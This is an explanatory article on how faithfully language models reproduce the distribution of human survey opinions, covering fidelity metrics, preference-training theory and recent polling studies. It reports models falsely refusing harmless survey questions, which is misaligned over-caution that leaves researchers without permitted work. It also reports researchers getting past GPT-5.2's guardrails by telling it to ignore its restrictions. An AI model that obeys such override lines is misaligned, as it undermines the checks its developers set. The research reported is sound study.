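# Why language models represent some human disagreements more faithfully than others

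## What faithful representation means and how it is measured

People increasingly use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out what other people think. A student may ask a chatbot how Muslims regard interest on loans, and a market researcher may have a model fill in a questionnaire two thousand times in place of two thousand customers. These uses depend on fidelity, which is how closely the spread of a model's answers for a population matches the spread of that population's real answers.

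Fidelity varies a great deal from question to question, even for one model in one survey. In December 2025 the American polling firm Verasight surveyed 2,000 US adults and had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answer the same questions for each respondent from a short description giving the person's age, sex, race, education, income, state, politics and 2024 vote. *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, 2026) reports that on the acceptability of restricting Black Lives Matter protests, the model's percentages differed from the real ones by an average of 2.5 points per answer option. But when asked how important an undergraduate degree is in today's job market, GPT-5.2 answered "somewhat important" for every respondent. The tables in Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* show that 43 percent of the real respondents chose that answer, while 20 percent said "extremely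 important", 23 percent were in the middle, 10 percent said "somewhat unimportant" and 5 percent said "very unimportant".

This result is surprising because Americans argue bitterly about those protests and developers train chatbots to be careful about race, whereas few people mind discussing whether college pays. Morris and Leff think the protest question was easy because the news is full of politics and because party loyalty predicts the answer. Both explanations may be right, but news coverage and party loyalty go together in this survey, so we can't separate their effects using it. Verasight sells surveys of people, which gives it a commercial reason to find fault with synthetic ones. However, it published both sets of percentages side by side, and the gap on the degree question is too wide to be a matter of interpretation.

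Models also err in different directions. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. Depending on the topic, the models either understated or exaggerated the differences between groups, and they rarely identified correctly which groups differ most. The question is why models come close on some disagreements but understate or exaggerate others.

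### How developers make a model

Developers build a chat model in stages. They first feed a neural network an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjust it to improve its predictions of the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting base model continues documents, and at each step it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on one word, while after "My favourite kind of music is", it spreads over many.

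That output has the same form as a poll result. A pollster's table for a question with five answers is a probability distribution, meaning five non-negative shares that add up to one. For the degree question, the poll's shares are 0.20, 0.43, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.05, rounded. If a researcher writes a prompt that lists the question and its lettered answers and ends just before the answer letter, a base model's probabilities for A to E form the same kind of distribution, so the researcher can compare the two.

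Everything after this first stage is post-training. Developers train the base model on examples of an assistant replying as they want it to. In preference training, people (or other models standing in for them) compare replies to a request, and the developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. Refusal training teaches the model to decline some requests, such as those for help with a weapon, but it can also cause false refusals, where the model declines something harmless like a survey question. Morris and Leff met this kind of barrier with GPT-5.2. Because of guardrails around generating attitudes for minority groups, they had to add lines telling the model to ignore its restrictions.

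Pretraining rewards a base model for matching its probabilities to the variety of what people wrote, while later training rewards an assistant for giving a single reply that people like.

### Four things to ask a model for

Claims that a model "represents" a group often leave unclear what somebody asked it to do. There are at least four possibilities.

The simplest method is to ask the question with no further instruction and record the model's own answer. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) did this with a small model called phi-3, asking it 193 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of attitudes, 500 times each. Repeating a question produces a distribution of answers because the software picks each token partly at random. That distribution shows how one model's replies vary and does not represent a population of respondents.

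A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a person or a member of a group with stated traits. A model's steerability is how well such instructions, or examples, lead it to a chosen group's view. Williams and colleagues used ten broad personas, such as a German or a conservative, and again sampled many answers from each. Morris and Leff wrote one persona per real respondent. The second method can hide disagreement. If 60 percent of every kind of person would say yes to a question, the best guess about any one of them is yes, so a model that makes its best guess each time will make the population appear unanimous.

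This may well be what happened with the degree question. In Verasight's tables, "somewhat important" is the most common real answer in every age, income, education, party and racial group, and GPT-5.2 gave that answer for everybody. But this cannot explain the model's answers when Verasight asked how often people unplug from all their devices for at least an hour. Among the real respondents, 25 percent said daily, 21 percent a few times a week, 11 percent a few times a month, 26 percent rarely and 16 percent never. The model put 53 percent on "a few times a month", the least common real answer, and nobody on "daily" or "never".

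Researchers can instead ask a model to estimate how a group's answers are distributed. For *SIMBENCH*, a benchmark that combines 20 datasets of human answers, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) described a group to each post-trained model and asked what percentage of it would choose each option, in whole numbers adding up to 100. The model can then use what it has learned about the group without answering as one member at a time. For base models, they used token probabilities. They chose different methods because post-trained models were substantially closer to the human data when they stated percentages than when the researchers read their token probabilities. The same model can therefore look better or worse on the same question depending on the method, and comparing a base model with its assistant version on this benchmark changes both the model and the method.

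The fourth request is for a prose description of what a group such as Catholics, gun owners or new parents believes. This is the most common request in everyday use and the hardest to score, because there are no percentages to check. A critic has to judge whether the description uses "most" and "some" accurately and whether it mentions dissenters.

A model can succeed at one of these and fail at another. It could estimate, correctly, that 43 percent of Americans find a degree somewhat important, and still answer "somewhat important" for every persona. Even within one kind of request, an accurate total can include large errors for subgroups and individuals. An earlier Verasight experiment with "digital twins", personas modelled on particular real people, came within about four points of the real figure for approval of Donald Trump because mistakes in opposite directions largely cancelled out.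 Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that errors reached 30 points in small subgroups, and that the model misclassified about 20 percent of the people who disapproved of Trump as approving of him.

### Measuring spread and distance

Early tests often compared averages, but a population in which everyone is lukewarm has the same average as one split evenly between love and hatred. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT adopt personas and rate its warmth towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings came close to those of a large American survey, but the individual ratings varied less than people's did. Researchers therefore now mostly compare whole distributions.

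Entropy is a number for how spread out one distribution is. With $K$ answer options and $p_k$ the share of people choosing option $k$, the normalised version is

$$H(p) = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k ,$$

where options nobody chooses count as zero. It is 0 when all agree and 1 when every option is equally common. A yes-or-no question that divides people 80 to 20 has an entropy of 0.72, and one that divides them 60 to 40 already has 0.97. For the degree question the real answers have an entropy of 0.87 and GPT-5.2's have 0. A question with high entropy among humans is a contested question, and one with low entropy is a consensus question.

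Entropy does not depend on the order of the answers. A group split between "extremely important" and "very unimportant" gets the same value as a group split between "extremely" and "somewhat" important, although only the first group holds opposing views. Williams and colleagues therefore measure spread by variance, relative to the width of the scale. On a five-point question, this gives the first group sixteen times the value of the second.

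Two distributions can have equal entropy and still disagree about everything, so fidelity also needs a measure of distance. The plainest is total variation distance. If $p$ is the human distribution and $q$ the model's,

$$TV(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |p_k - q_k| .$$

Total variation distance runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of respondents who would have to change their answer to turn one distribution into the other. On the degree question it is 0.57. Morris and Leff's average error instead averages the gaps between the two distributions across the answer options. It is 23 percentage points for the degree question and 2.5 for the protest question.

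Total variation also ignores order. Suppose a whole group answers "extremely important". A model that puts them all at "somewhat important" and a model that puts them all at "very unimportant" both get the worst possible distance, 1. Normalised earth mover's distance repairs this. The name comes from picturing each distribution as a heap of earth: the cost of reshaping one heap into the other is the amount of earth times the number of steps it travels. For ordered answers, let $P_k$ be the share of people who chose option $k$ or an earlier one, and $Q_k$ the same running total in the model's answers. Then

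$$nEMD(p,q) = \frac{|P_1 - Q_1| + |P_2 - Q_2| + \dots + |P_{K-1} - Q_{K-1}|}{K-1} .$$

On this measure the first of those two models gets 0.25 and the second gets 1.

On the degree question, the running totals are 20, 63, 86 and 96 percent for people and 0, 100, 100 and 100 percent for the model. The gaps of 20, 37, 14 and 4 points add up to 75, which divided by four gives a distance of about 0.19. This is still poor, but much better than the earlier 0.57 for the same error, because "somewhat important" is within one step of the answers 86 percent of people gave. Earth mover's distance gives only a small penalty to a model that places everyone near the middle of opinion, so high accuracy reported with this measure may partly reflect that. Williams and colleagues use it, under its other name, Wasserstein distance, for ordered answers and total variation for unordered ones. The two measures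 are equal when there are only two answers.

### Accuracy, adaptability and structure

A model can match each group fairly well and still get the differences between groups wrong. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, September 2026) is a framework that splits the problem into three parts. For $n$ groups, let $s_i$ be the survey's distribution for group $i$ and $m_i$ the model's.

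Accuracy is one minus the average distance between the model's answers for a group and that group's real answers:

$$S_{acc} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} nEMD(s_i, m_i) .$$

Adaptability concerns the amount of difference between groups. One measures the distance between every pair of groups, once in the model's answers and once in the survey's, and takes the ratio of the two medians:

$$A = \frac{\mathrm{median}_{i<j}\; nEMD(m_i, m_j)}{\mathrm{median}_{i<j}\; nEMD(s_i, s_j)}, \qquad S_{adapt} = \min(A, 1/A) .$$

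A ratio below 1 means the model compresses the real differences, and a ratio above 1 means it exaggerates them. Halving the differences lowers the score as much as doubling them, and a ratio of zero gets a score of zero.

Structure concerns which groups differ. It is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two lists of pairwise distances, which is 1 when the pairs that stand far apart in the survey are also the ones that stand far apart in the model's answers. Negative values count as zero, so $S_{struct} = \max(0, \rho)$. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three:

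$$PFS = (S_{acc} \cdot S_{adapt} \cdot S_{struct})^{1/3} .$$

An example shows why all three are necessary. Suppose groups A, B and C are the same size, and 80, 60 and 40 percent of their members, respectively, say yes to a question. The task for three models is to reproduce these percentages.

| | A | B | C | Pooled | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
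| Real answers | 80% | 60% | 40% | 60% | | | | |
| Model 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.867 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 100% | 60% | 20% | 60% | 0.867 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Model 3 | 60% | 80% | 40% | 60% | 0.867 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three models match the pooled 60 percent exactly. Each misses two groups by 20 points and gets the third right, for an average error of 0.133 and an accuracy of 0.867. The real distances are 0.2 between A and B, 0.4 between A and C, and 0.2 between B and C, with a median of 0.2. Model 1's distances are all zero, so the disagreement is lost. Model 2's distances are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4, which are twice their real size but in the right order. Model 3's are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. Its median is correct, but B and C are furthest apart instead of A and C. The rank correlation is −0.5, which counts as zero.

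Model 2 also shows that a model can exaggerate differences between groups while understating disagreement within them. In reality a fifth of group A says no, but in the model nobody does. Smith (2026) describes both errors in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a study for the Pew Research Center. Synthetic respondents tend to differ too much by demographic group and to give some answers almost unanimously.

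The framework uses a geometric mean because an ordinary average would give Model 3 a fairly high score of 0.62, even though it assigned people's opinions to the wrong groups. The drawback is that a zero on any component makes the whole score zero, so Models 1 and 3 get the same score although they fail in different ways. In the framework's first large trial, structure was nearly always the weakest component.

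A model can also score well while assigning opinions to the wrong groups. Suppose a fourth model gives 40, 60 and 80 percent, swapping the opinions of A and C. The distances between the groups match the real ones, so adaptability and structure are both 1. Accuracy is only 0.733, but the overall score is 0.90, well above Model 2's. Structure measures how far apart the groups are, not which side each is on, so a reader of these scores should look at the three parts as well as the total.

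da Silva and colleagues add a warning about adaptability: whether a model seems to compress or exaggerate depends partly on whether researchers read its token probabilities or sample full answers, so comparisons should keep to one method. And the framework takes one question at a time. A model might reproduce support for each of two policies and miss the fact that the supporters of one tend to oppose the other. To catch this, Williams and colleagues compute how strongly each pair of questions moves together across groups, first in the survey and then in the model's answers, and compare the two sets of correlations. They tried persona prompts and also a model with extra training on text written by members of each group. The extra training brought the answers to single questions closer to the real ones. Neither method fully recovered the correlations.

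### Contested questions and sensitive topics

A question can be "controversial" in two ways. It can be contested, meaning that people's answers are widely spread, which entropy measures. It can also concern a sensitive topic, meaning one on which developers train models to be cautious.

Musical taste and humour are contested but hardly sensitive, as is the question about unplugging from devices. Even some of the best models that Hu and colleagues tested did worse on Jester, a SimBench dataset of people's joke ratings, than a guess of equal shares for every answer. Developers train models to take great care with anything that touches on suicide, but hardly anyone disagrees that a suicidal friend should get help. Abortion is both contested and sensitive, as are the Black Lives Matter protests in the United States. GPT-5.2 did well on the protest question, but Morris and Leff had told it to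 ignore its restrictions, and it might have done worse with an ordinary request.

If wide disagreement is enough to cause errors, models should do as badly on jokes and device habits as on abortion. If trained caution is the cause, the errors should be concentrated on sensitive topics, including those on which nearly everyone agrees, and should not appear on jokes. The degree question is already evidence against caution as the only cause, because developers have little reason to train a model to be cautious about the job market.

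## What theory predicts about uneven fidelity

The goals developers set in training give a reason to expect uneven fidelity, because preference training usually reduces fidelity more where people disagree. The argument is simple enough to work through with numbers, but it doesn't explain why a model would do worse on religion than on music.

### Text prediction and the cost of leaving a view out

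Suppose that a question gets the answer yes in 60 percent of the training text and no in the other 40 percent. During pretraining, the loss for each answer is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so an answer that had almost no probability is very costly. If $p(y)$ is the share of answer $y$ in the text and $q(y)$ is the model's probability for it, the average loss is

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + \text{constant}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} .$$

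The constant depends only on the text. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are equal. Its value depends on which distribution comes first. Here the average is taken over the answers in the text, so the loss penalizes the model for every view it leaves out. A model that always answers yes has an infinite loss, because it assigns zero probability to the answer given in 40 percent of the text. A model at 90/10 has a divergence of 0.31, and only a model at 60/40 has a divergence of zero.

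The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, averages over the model's answers, so an answer the model never gives adds nothing. By this measure, the model that always says yes scores only 0.51. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the forward direction as mode covering and the reverse as mode seeking. A mode is a peak in the distribution, such as a popular answer.

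A low forward divergence also guarantees that the model's answers are spread about as widely as people's. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measure spread by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt agree, which is 0.52 for a 60/40 split. They prove that this chance differs between people and the model by at most the square root of the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. A divergence of 0.01 therefore allows a gap of at most 0.1.

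But pretraining teaches a model to match the text, not the population. People who write more count for more, and a group that rarely appears in the data gives the model little to learn from. Skobelev and colleagues show that scarce data can make a model's answers too narrow or too spread out, depending partly on where the model starts. The answers will be too narrow if its starting guess already favours a group's most popular answer too heavily, and too spread out if that guess is nearly even. The researchers found errors in both directions when they trained small networks on artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew.

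Four post-trained models then received extra training on answers from three large surveys. Before this training, three of the four repeated answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the human respondents did on the median question. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human level.

### Preference training and the best-rated answer

For preference training, developers usually turn people's choices between replies into a reward, a number $r(y)$ for each reply $y$. The standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the share of raters who prefer one reply to another depends only on the difference in reward. An advantage of 1 corresponds to about 73 percent of raters preferring that reply. The developers then adjust the model to maximise

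$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[r(y)] - b\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}) .$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's replies. The second is a penalty for leaving the base model, and $b$ sets its strength. (In practice the reference is often a base model that has already had some training on example answers.)

Without the penalty, even a tiny majority of raters would determine which reply the model gives. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, imagine that 51 percent of raters prefer one of two replies. That reply earns slightly more reward, so a model that maximises reward alone gives it every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure to collapse onto one outcome to the reward term, and holds that the penalty only counteracts that pressure.

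With the penalty, the best possible model is

$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/b},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof, which *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) sets out, takes two steps. Solving this equation for the reward gives $r(y) = b\log\big(Z\,p^*(y)/p_{\text{base}}(y)\big)$. Putting that into the objective cancels $p_{\text{base}}$ and leaves $b\log Z - b\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$. The first part is fixed, so the maximum comes when $q$ equals $p^*$. Preference training is thus a reverse-KL problem whose target is the base model's distribution, tilted towards reward. Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat it as a kind of belief updating, in which the base model supplies the prior and the reward acts as evidence.

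With a reward advantage of 1 and $b = 0.5$, the tilt multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If the base model gives that answer a probability of 60 percent, its odds rise from 1.5 to 11.1, and its probability rises to 92 percent.

| Base model's split | If raters favour the majority answer | If raters favour the minority answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 92/8, a shift of 32 points | 17/83, a shift of 43 points |
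| 95/5 | 99/1, a shift of 4 points | 72/28, a shift of 23 points |

If the base model matched the population, each shift is also the trained model's total variation distance from the population. The same pressure therefore moves the model further from the population on the contested question in both columns. For small rewards, the shift is roughly $p(1-p)$ times the reward advantage divided by $b$, where $p$ is the favoured answer's starting share, so it is about five times as large for a 60/40 split as for a 95/5 split.

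The prediction that contested questions suffer more depends on mild pressure or on raters favouring the majority answer. If $b$ is halved to 0.25, which strengthens the pressure, and raters favour the minority answer, the consensus question suffers more: the shifts become 57 points for the 60/40 question and 69 points for the 95/5 question.

### When raters favour the common answer

Hu and colleagues, who found that post-training helped on consensus questions and hurt on the most contested ones, explain this by the contrast between mode covering and mode seeking. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this contrast matters less than it sounds. A model flexible enough to match its target, even one with several peaks, will match it under either direction of KL divergence. Any narrowing is already in the tilted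 target, and its size depends on the reward differences, the base probabilities and the penalty weight $b$. At $b = 0.001$, which they describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than $10^{43}$. But if two answers earn exactly the same reward, a 60/40 split between them stays 60/40 however weak the penalty is.

If raters don't care which opinion a reply expresses, preference training should not change the balance of opinions. But raters may not be neutral, because people prefer familiar, predictable text, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling*. They represent this preference by adding a term $\alpha \log p_{\text{base}}(y)$ to the reward. The tilt then raises the base probabilities to the power $1 + \alpha/b$, which makes common answers more common even when all answers are equally good.

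To test the idea, *Verbalized Sampling* compares 6,874 pairs of replies that human raters had marked as equally correct. The raters tended to judge a reply more helpful than its pair if a base model assigned it a higher probability, and the estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. This is good evidence that raters prefer typical text, but weaker evidence about opinions, because a rater can prefer fluent wording without preferring popular views.

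The same formula can shrink or widen the differences between groups, depending on which of the two kinds of reward applies. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another say yes. If raters favour yes regardless of who is speaking, with the same numbers as before, the groups move to 92 and 83 percent, and the difference shrinks from 20 points to 9. If raters favour whatever is typical of each group, and the power is 2, the groups move to 69 and 31 percent, and the difference grows to 38 points.

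This calculation assumes that the tilt also operates when a prompt asks for a group's view, which developers may never have trained directly. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested how far such pressure spreads. They trained three models towards one side of six cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism, using questions about everyday decisions. At first, the models were easy to steer towards either side. As training went on, the favoured side came to dominate their ordinary answers, and they became worse at answering from the other side when told to. Both effects also appeared on questions about work and family, which the researchers had kept out of training.

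Most of these failures happened because the models could no longer tell which answer matched the value they had been told to follow. Refusal accounted for only a small share. When Dierking and colleagues retrained one model, Llama-3.1, only to recognise matching answers, its steerability rose from near zero to over 90 percent, while its default view stayed largely the same. Real assistants get mixed rather than one-sided training, so they have probably lost less steerability than these models did.

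The theory applies to religion and politics in the same way as to any other topic. It predicts the same shift for two questions with the same base split and the same reward difference, whether they concern the afterlife or jazz. If models represent disagreement about the afterlife less faithfully, then the base model started from a worse estimate, training favoured one answer more strongly, or the test treated the two questions differently.

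### Four explanations and their predictions

Scarce data would leave the base model with a poor estimate of a group's views. The tilt would narrow the range of views on every contested question. Training for refusal and caution would add to this narrowing on sensitive topics. For instance, it could give a low reward to any harsh statement about a religion, even one that many members of a group would endorse. Part of the gap may also be an artefact of how researchers ask their questions.

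Researchers can check whether a model has learned a group's views by using a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from the model's internal activity. If the probe can recover views that the model's answers misstate, scarce data is unlikely to be the cause.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Base models fail on the same groups; added data helps; probes find little | A base model does well on a group that its assistant version gets wrong |
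| General narrowing in post-training | Error grows with the entropy of people's answers, on any topic; base models do better on contested questions | Equally contested topics come out very differently |
| Refusal and caution | Gaps cluster on particular groups and sensitive topics, and vary by developer | Every developer's models, including base models, fail on the same groups |
| Measurement artefact | Error moves with the question format | The same gaps appear in every format |

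These explanations can all be true at once, and some of their predictions overlap. Skobelev and colleagues trained models on survey data and brought them closer to the human spread, as the scarce-data explanation predicts. But the models were already post-trained, so the new data may have reversed an earlier narrowing instead of supplying missing knowledge. Training a base model on the same data would be a cleaner test.

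Comparisons between base models and assistants depend heavily on the response format. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 59 questions on economic issues from a Pew survey. The models either replied in free text as interviewees, with another model sorting the replies into the survey's options, or estimated the percentages directly. For the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model, the average total variation distance in the interviews was 0.27 for the base model and 0.43 for the assistant. When the models estimated percentages, the distance was 0.22 for the base model and 0.19 for the assistant. A researcher who used only one format could therefore conclude that post-training either damages or improves knowledge of public opinion, depending on the format chosen.

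### An assistant playing a group member

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest a reason for this reversal. A base model can continue an interview with a Republican much as it would any other document. A post-trained model may instead answer as an assistant playing a Republican, so every answer comes from one character. That character would do well when asked for percentages, because a helpful assistant answers factual questions using what the model has learned.

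The assistant hypothesis builds on *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of the AI company Anthropic. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They also discuss possible actors within the model, some who play their part faithfully and others who let their own aims distort it. Fidelity would suffer if the Assistant were an unfaithful actor or could play only a narrow range of characters.

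In one of their experiments, they wrote a message in which a human tosses a coin to choose between a dice problem (heads) and working out how to poison a city's water (tails). They stopped just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the human's message. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 such pairings, the post-trained model favoured the task that the Assistant prefers, while its base model typically stayed near even. The Assistant's preferences apparently influenced what the model wrote for the human. However, a general aversion to dangerous text could have the same effect, and the humans in these messages were reporting coin tosses rather than expressing opinions.

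Grief-Albert and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation, that post-training may just reduce the entropy of the output, with no character involved. They had already raised the sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random, to 1.5 for the post-trained models' interviews, and the answers were still repetitive. That counts against the crudest version of this explanation. But the recognition failures that Dierking and colleagues found are hard for the assistant hypothesis to explain, since a model that merely softens a role should still recognize which statements belong to it.

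One way to test these explanations is to check the direction of the errors. If post-training only sharpens each group's distribution of answers, a persona's answers should cluster around that group's most common answer. If the Assistant persona still influences the answers, they should shift towards the one the model gives with no persona, even where most of the group disagrees with it. A reward that favours one answer regardless of the speaker would produce the same shift, so researchers would also have to examine the model's internals to tell the two causes apart.

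Marks and colleagues describe earlier work that found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal activity along which the model becomes more or less like an assistant. Researchers could push a model away from the assistant end while it answers as a member of a group, then compare its answers with those of the unmodified model, sampled with enough randomness to match their entropy. If the modified model came closer to the group's real answers, lower entropy alone could not explain the difference.

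## What surveys show about topics and groups

Opinion polls can be used to test how faithfully models represent disagreement, because pollsters publish real answers by age, income, religion and party. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, on topics ranging from science and politics to personal relationships. Pew's experts had worked to make the wording unambiguous, and multiple-choice questions fit easily into a prompt. The researchers gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the answers with how different groups of Americans had answered.

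Every model represented certain groups poorly, including people over 65, widowed people and Mormons. One model that OpenAI had tuned with human feedback gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99 percent, although the country was deeply divided about him. Those models are long obsolete, but researchers still find that their successors represent some groups less well than others and portray divided populations as united.

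### How much the newest models know

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested sixteen models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. They express accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people a pollster would have to question to do equally well. If a share $\theta_k$ of the population chooses option $k$, the squared errors of a poll of $n$ random people, summed over the options, average $V/n$, where

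$$V = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k(1-\theta_k).$$

A model whose squared errors average $G$ is therefore worth $r = V/G$ respondents. On Verasight's question about the importance of a degree, $V$ is 0.71 and the squared errors of GPT-5.2's unanimous answer add up to 0.43, so the answer was worth fewer than two people. One question is not enough to judge a model, and Bang and colleagues average over hundreds.

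Most of the models were asked to estimate percentages directly. On 961 questions from older surveys, the models' estimates were as accurate as polls of 6 to 23 respondents. Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate, at 23, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 21. For a question that divides people 60 to 40, a poll of 23 people typically misses by about 10 points. Assigning equal shares to every answer is as accurate as a poll of 4 people. Using another population's real answers to the same question is as accurate as a poll of 10, and more accurate than any of the five small open models.

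Performance varied widely around these averages. The best model was as accurate as a sample of 23 respondents on average, and it did better than that on three questions out of four, but the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of its squared error. It also did worse on surveys of Africa and Latin America and on a collection of questions from many countries, where it was only as accurate as a sample of 13 to 17 respondents.

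Some of the successes may come from recall. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, which American researchers have run and written about for decades, against 13 to 79 on the six other survey programmes. Bang and colleagues suspect that it had memorised published results, so they also tested the models on 250 questions from polls held in October and November 2026, after every model's training had ended. The models were worth 7 to 49 respondents on these questions, and their ranking barely changed. The scores were higher than on the older surveys because most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where every model does better.

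New polls often repeat familiar questions. Verasight reports that a simulator called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, its error was as large as 12.8 points. Pollsters have little need for a model on familiar questions, because earlier polls can predict the results better. When a weekly American poll repeated 44 questions within five weeks, the earlier result predicted the later one as accurately as a sample of 286 respondents would. The models' predictions were only as accurate as samples of 18 to 86 respondents.

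Models from different developers also tend to make the same mistakes. When the best model in Bang and colleagues' study missed by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93 percent of the time. Combining all sixteen models raised their worth on the older surveys only from 23 to 25 respondents. These results count against explanations based on one company's choices, at least for national totals. Bang and colleagues think the models probably learn from much the same public record and so lack the same information. Similar post-training at different companies could also cause these shared errors.

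### Which groups come out badly

In September 2026 Pew published an experiment in which its researchers built "digital twins" by giving a model a profile of each real respondent (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). They compared the twins' answers with the results of high-quality polls. The twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

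A general lean towards Democratic opinions would explain errors for Republicans, but it less easily explains errors for Black Americans, most of whom vote Democratic. The twins might have given Black adults the opinions of a typical Democrat, who is more liberal than many Black Democrats are, or made Black adults too uniform. The size of an error is not enough to determine which of these happened.

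Ratto found that the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. This result is for all the study's questions taken together, which cover health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. On the same question, two models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) finds a similar social gradient with a different kind of test. The researchers asked ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek value questions from the European Social Survey, without using personas. They asked each model each question 20 times and compared its most common answer with the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. A person's score on a question is one minus the distance between the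 two answers divided by the number of options, so a difference of one step on a five-point scale lowers the score by 0.2. The person's alignment score is the average over the questions.

| Comparison | Difference in average alignment |
|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| Most and least comfortable household finances | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

In each row the models were closer to the group named first. The differences are modest. Even the one between Sweden and Bulgaria is less than half a step on a five-point scale. But the models were fairly consistently closer to people with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs, and to non-religious people. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the countries to have the same mix of age, education, religion and other traits, most of the differences between countries remained.

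A few topics may account for much of the religious gap. Some of the questions concern gender equality and same-sex couples, and most models either decline these or answer in favour of equal rights, so they match people with traditional views less closely. The choice of questions also affects how much nationality matters. A person's country explained between 7 and 28 percent of the variation in alignment on the full set of questions, depending on the model, but much less for most models on 21 questions about basic personal values.

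This study measures how closely a model's own answers resemble each group's opinions, not how accurately the model can represent those opinions. A model's answers about same-sex couples could differ from those of most Muslims, and the model could still estimate accurately how Muslims would answer. A model can also score well by choosing the middle of the scale, which is never far from any answer. Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest alignment (0.745), often did this. Wightman and colleagues found that some groups' tendency to give extreme answers could not explain the main results. They dropped eight questions that not every model answered, most of them about controversial topics or particular institutions, so the comparison leaves out some of the questions on which trained caution would matter most. Refusal rates ranged from under 1 percent for Mistral Large to 21 percent for Claude Opus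 4.7.

### Whether describing a group helps

Ratto compared the models' persona answers with a simple rule that uses no information about individual groups and predicts the survey-wide average for all of them. The rule was more accurate, so a researcher who had the survey average would have done better to use it and ignore the models' group answers.

*Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) reports a similar result for individuals. In Chile, 1,991 adults chose between pairs of policy proposals. Models from three open families were then given a description of each person and made 20 of the same choices. On a held-out set of choices, picking the generally more popular proposal matched the person's choice 68 percent of the time, while the models matched it 53 to 61 percent of the time. Guessing would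 match it 50 percent of the time.

However, both simple rules use real survey data that the models did not have. A model can correctly predict how groups differ and still do worse than such a rule if its estimates for all groups are off by the same amount. Suppose that 65 percent of women and 55 percent of men support a policy, and a model predicts 50 and 40. It has the difference between the sexes right but misses both groups by 15 points. Using the average of 60 percent for both groups misses each by only 5.

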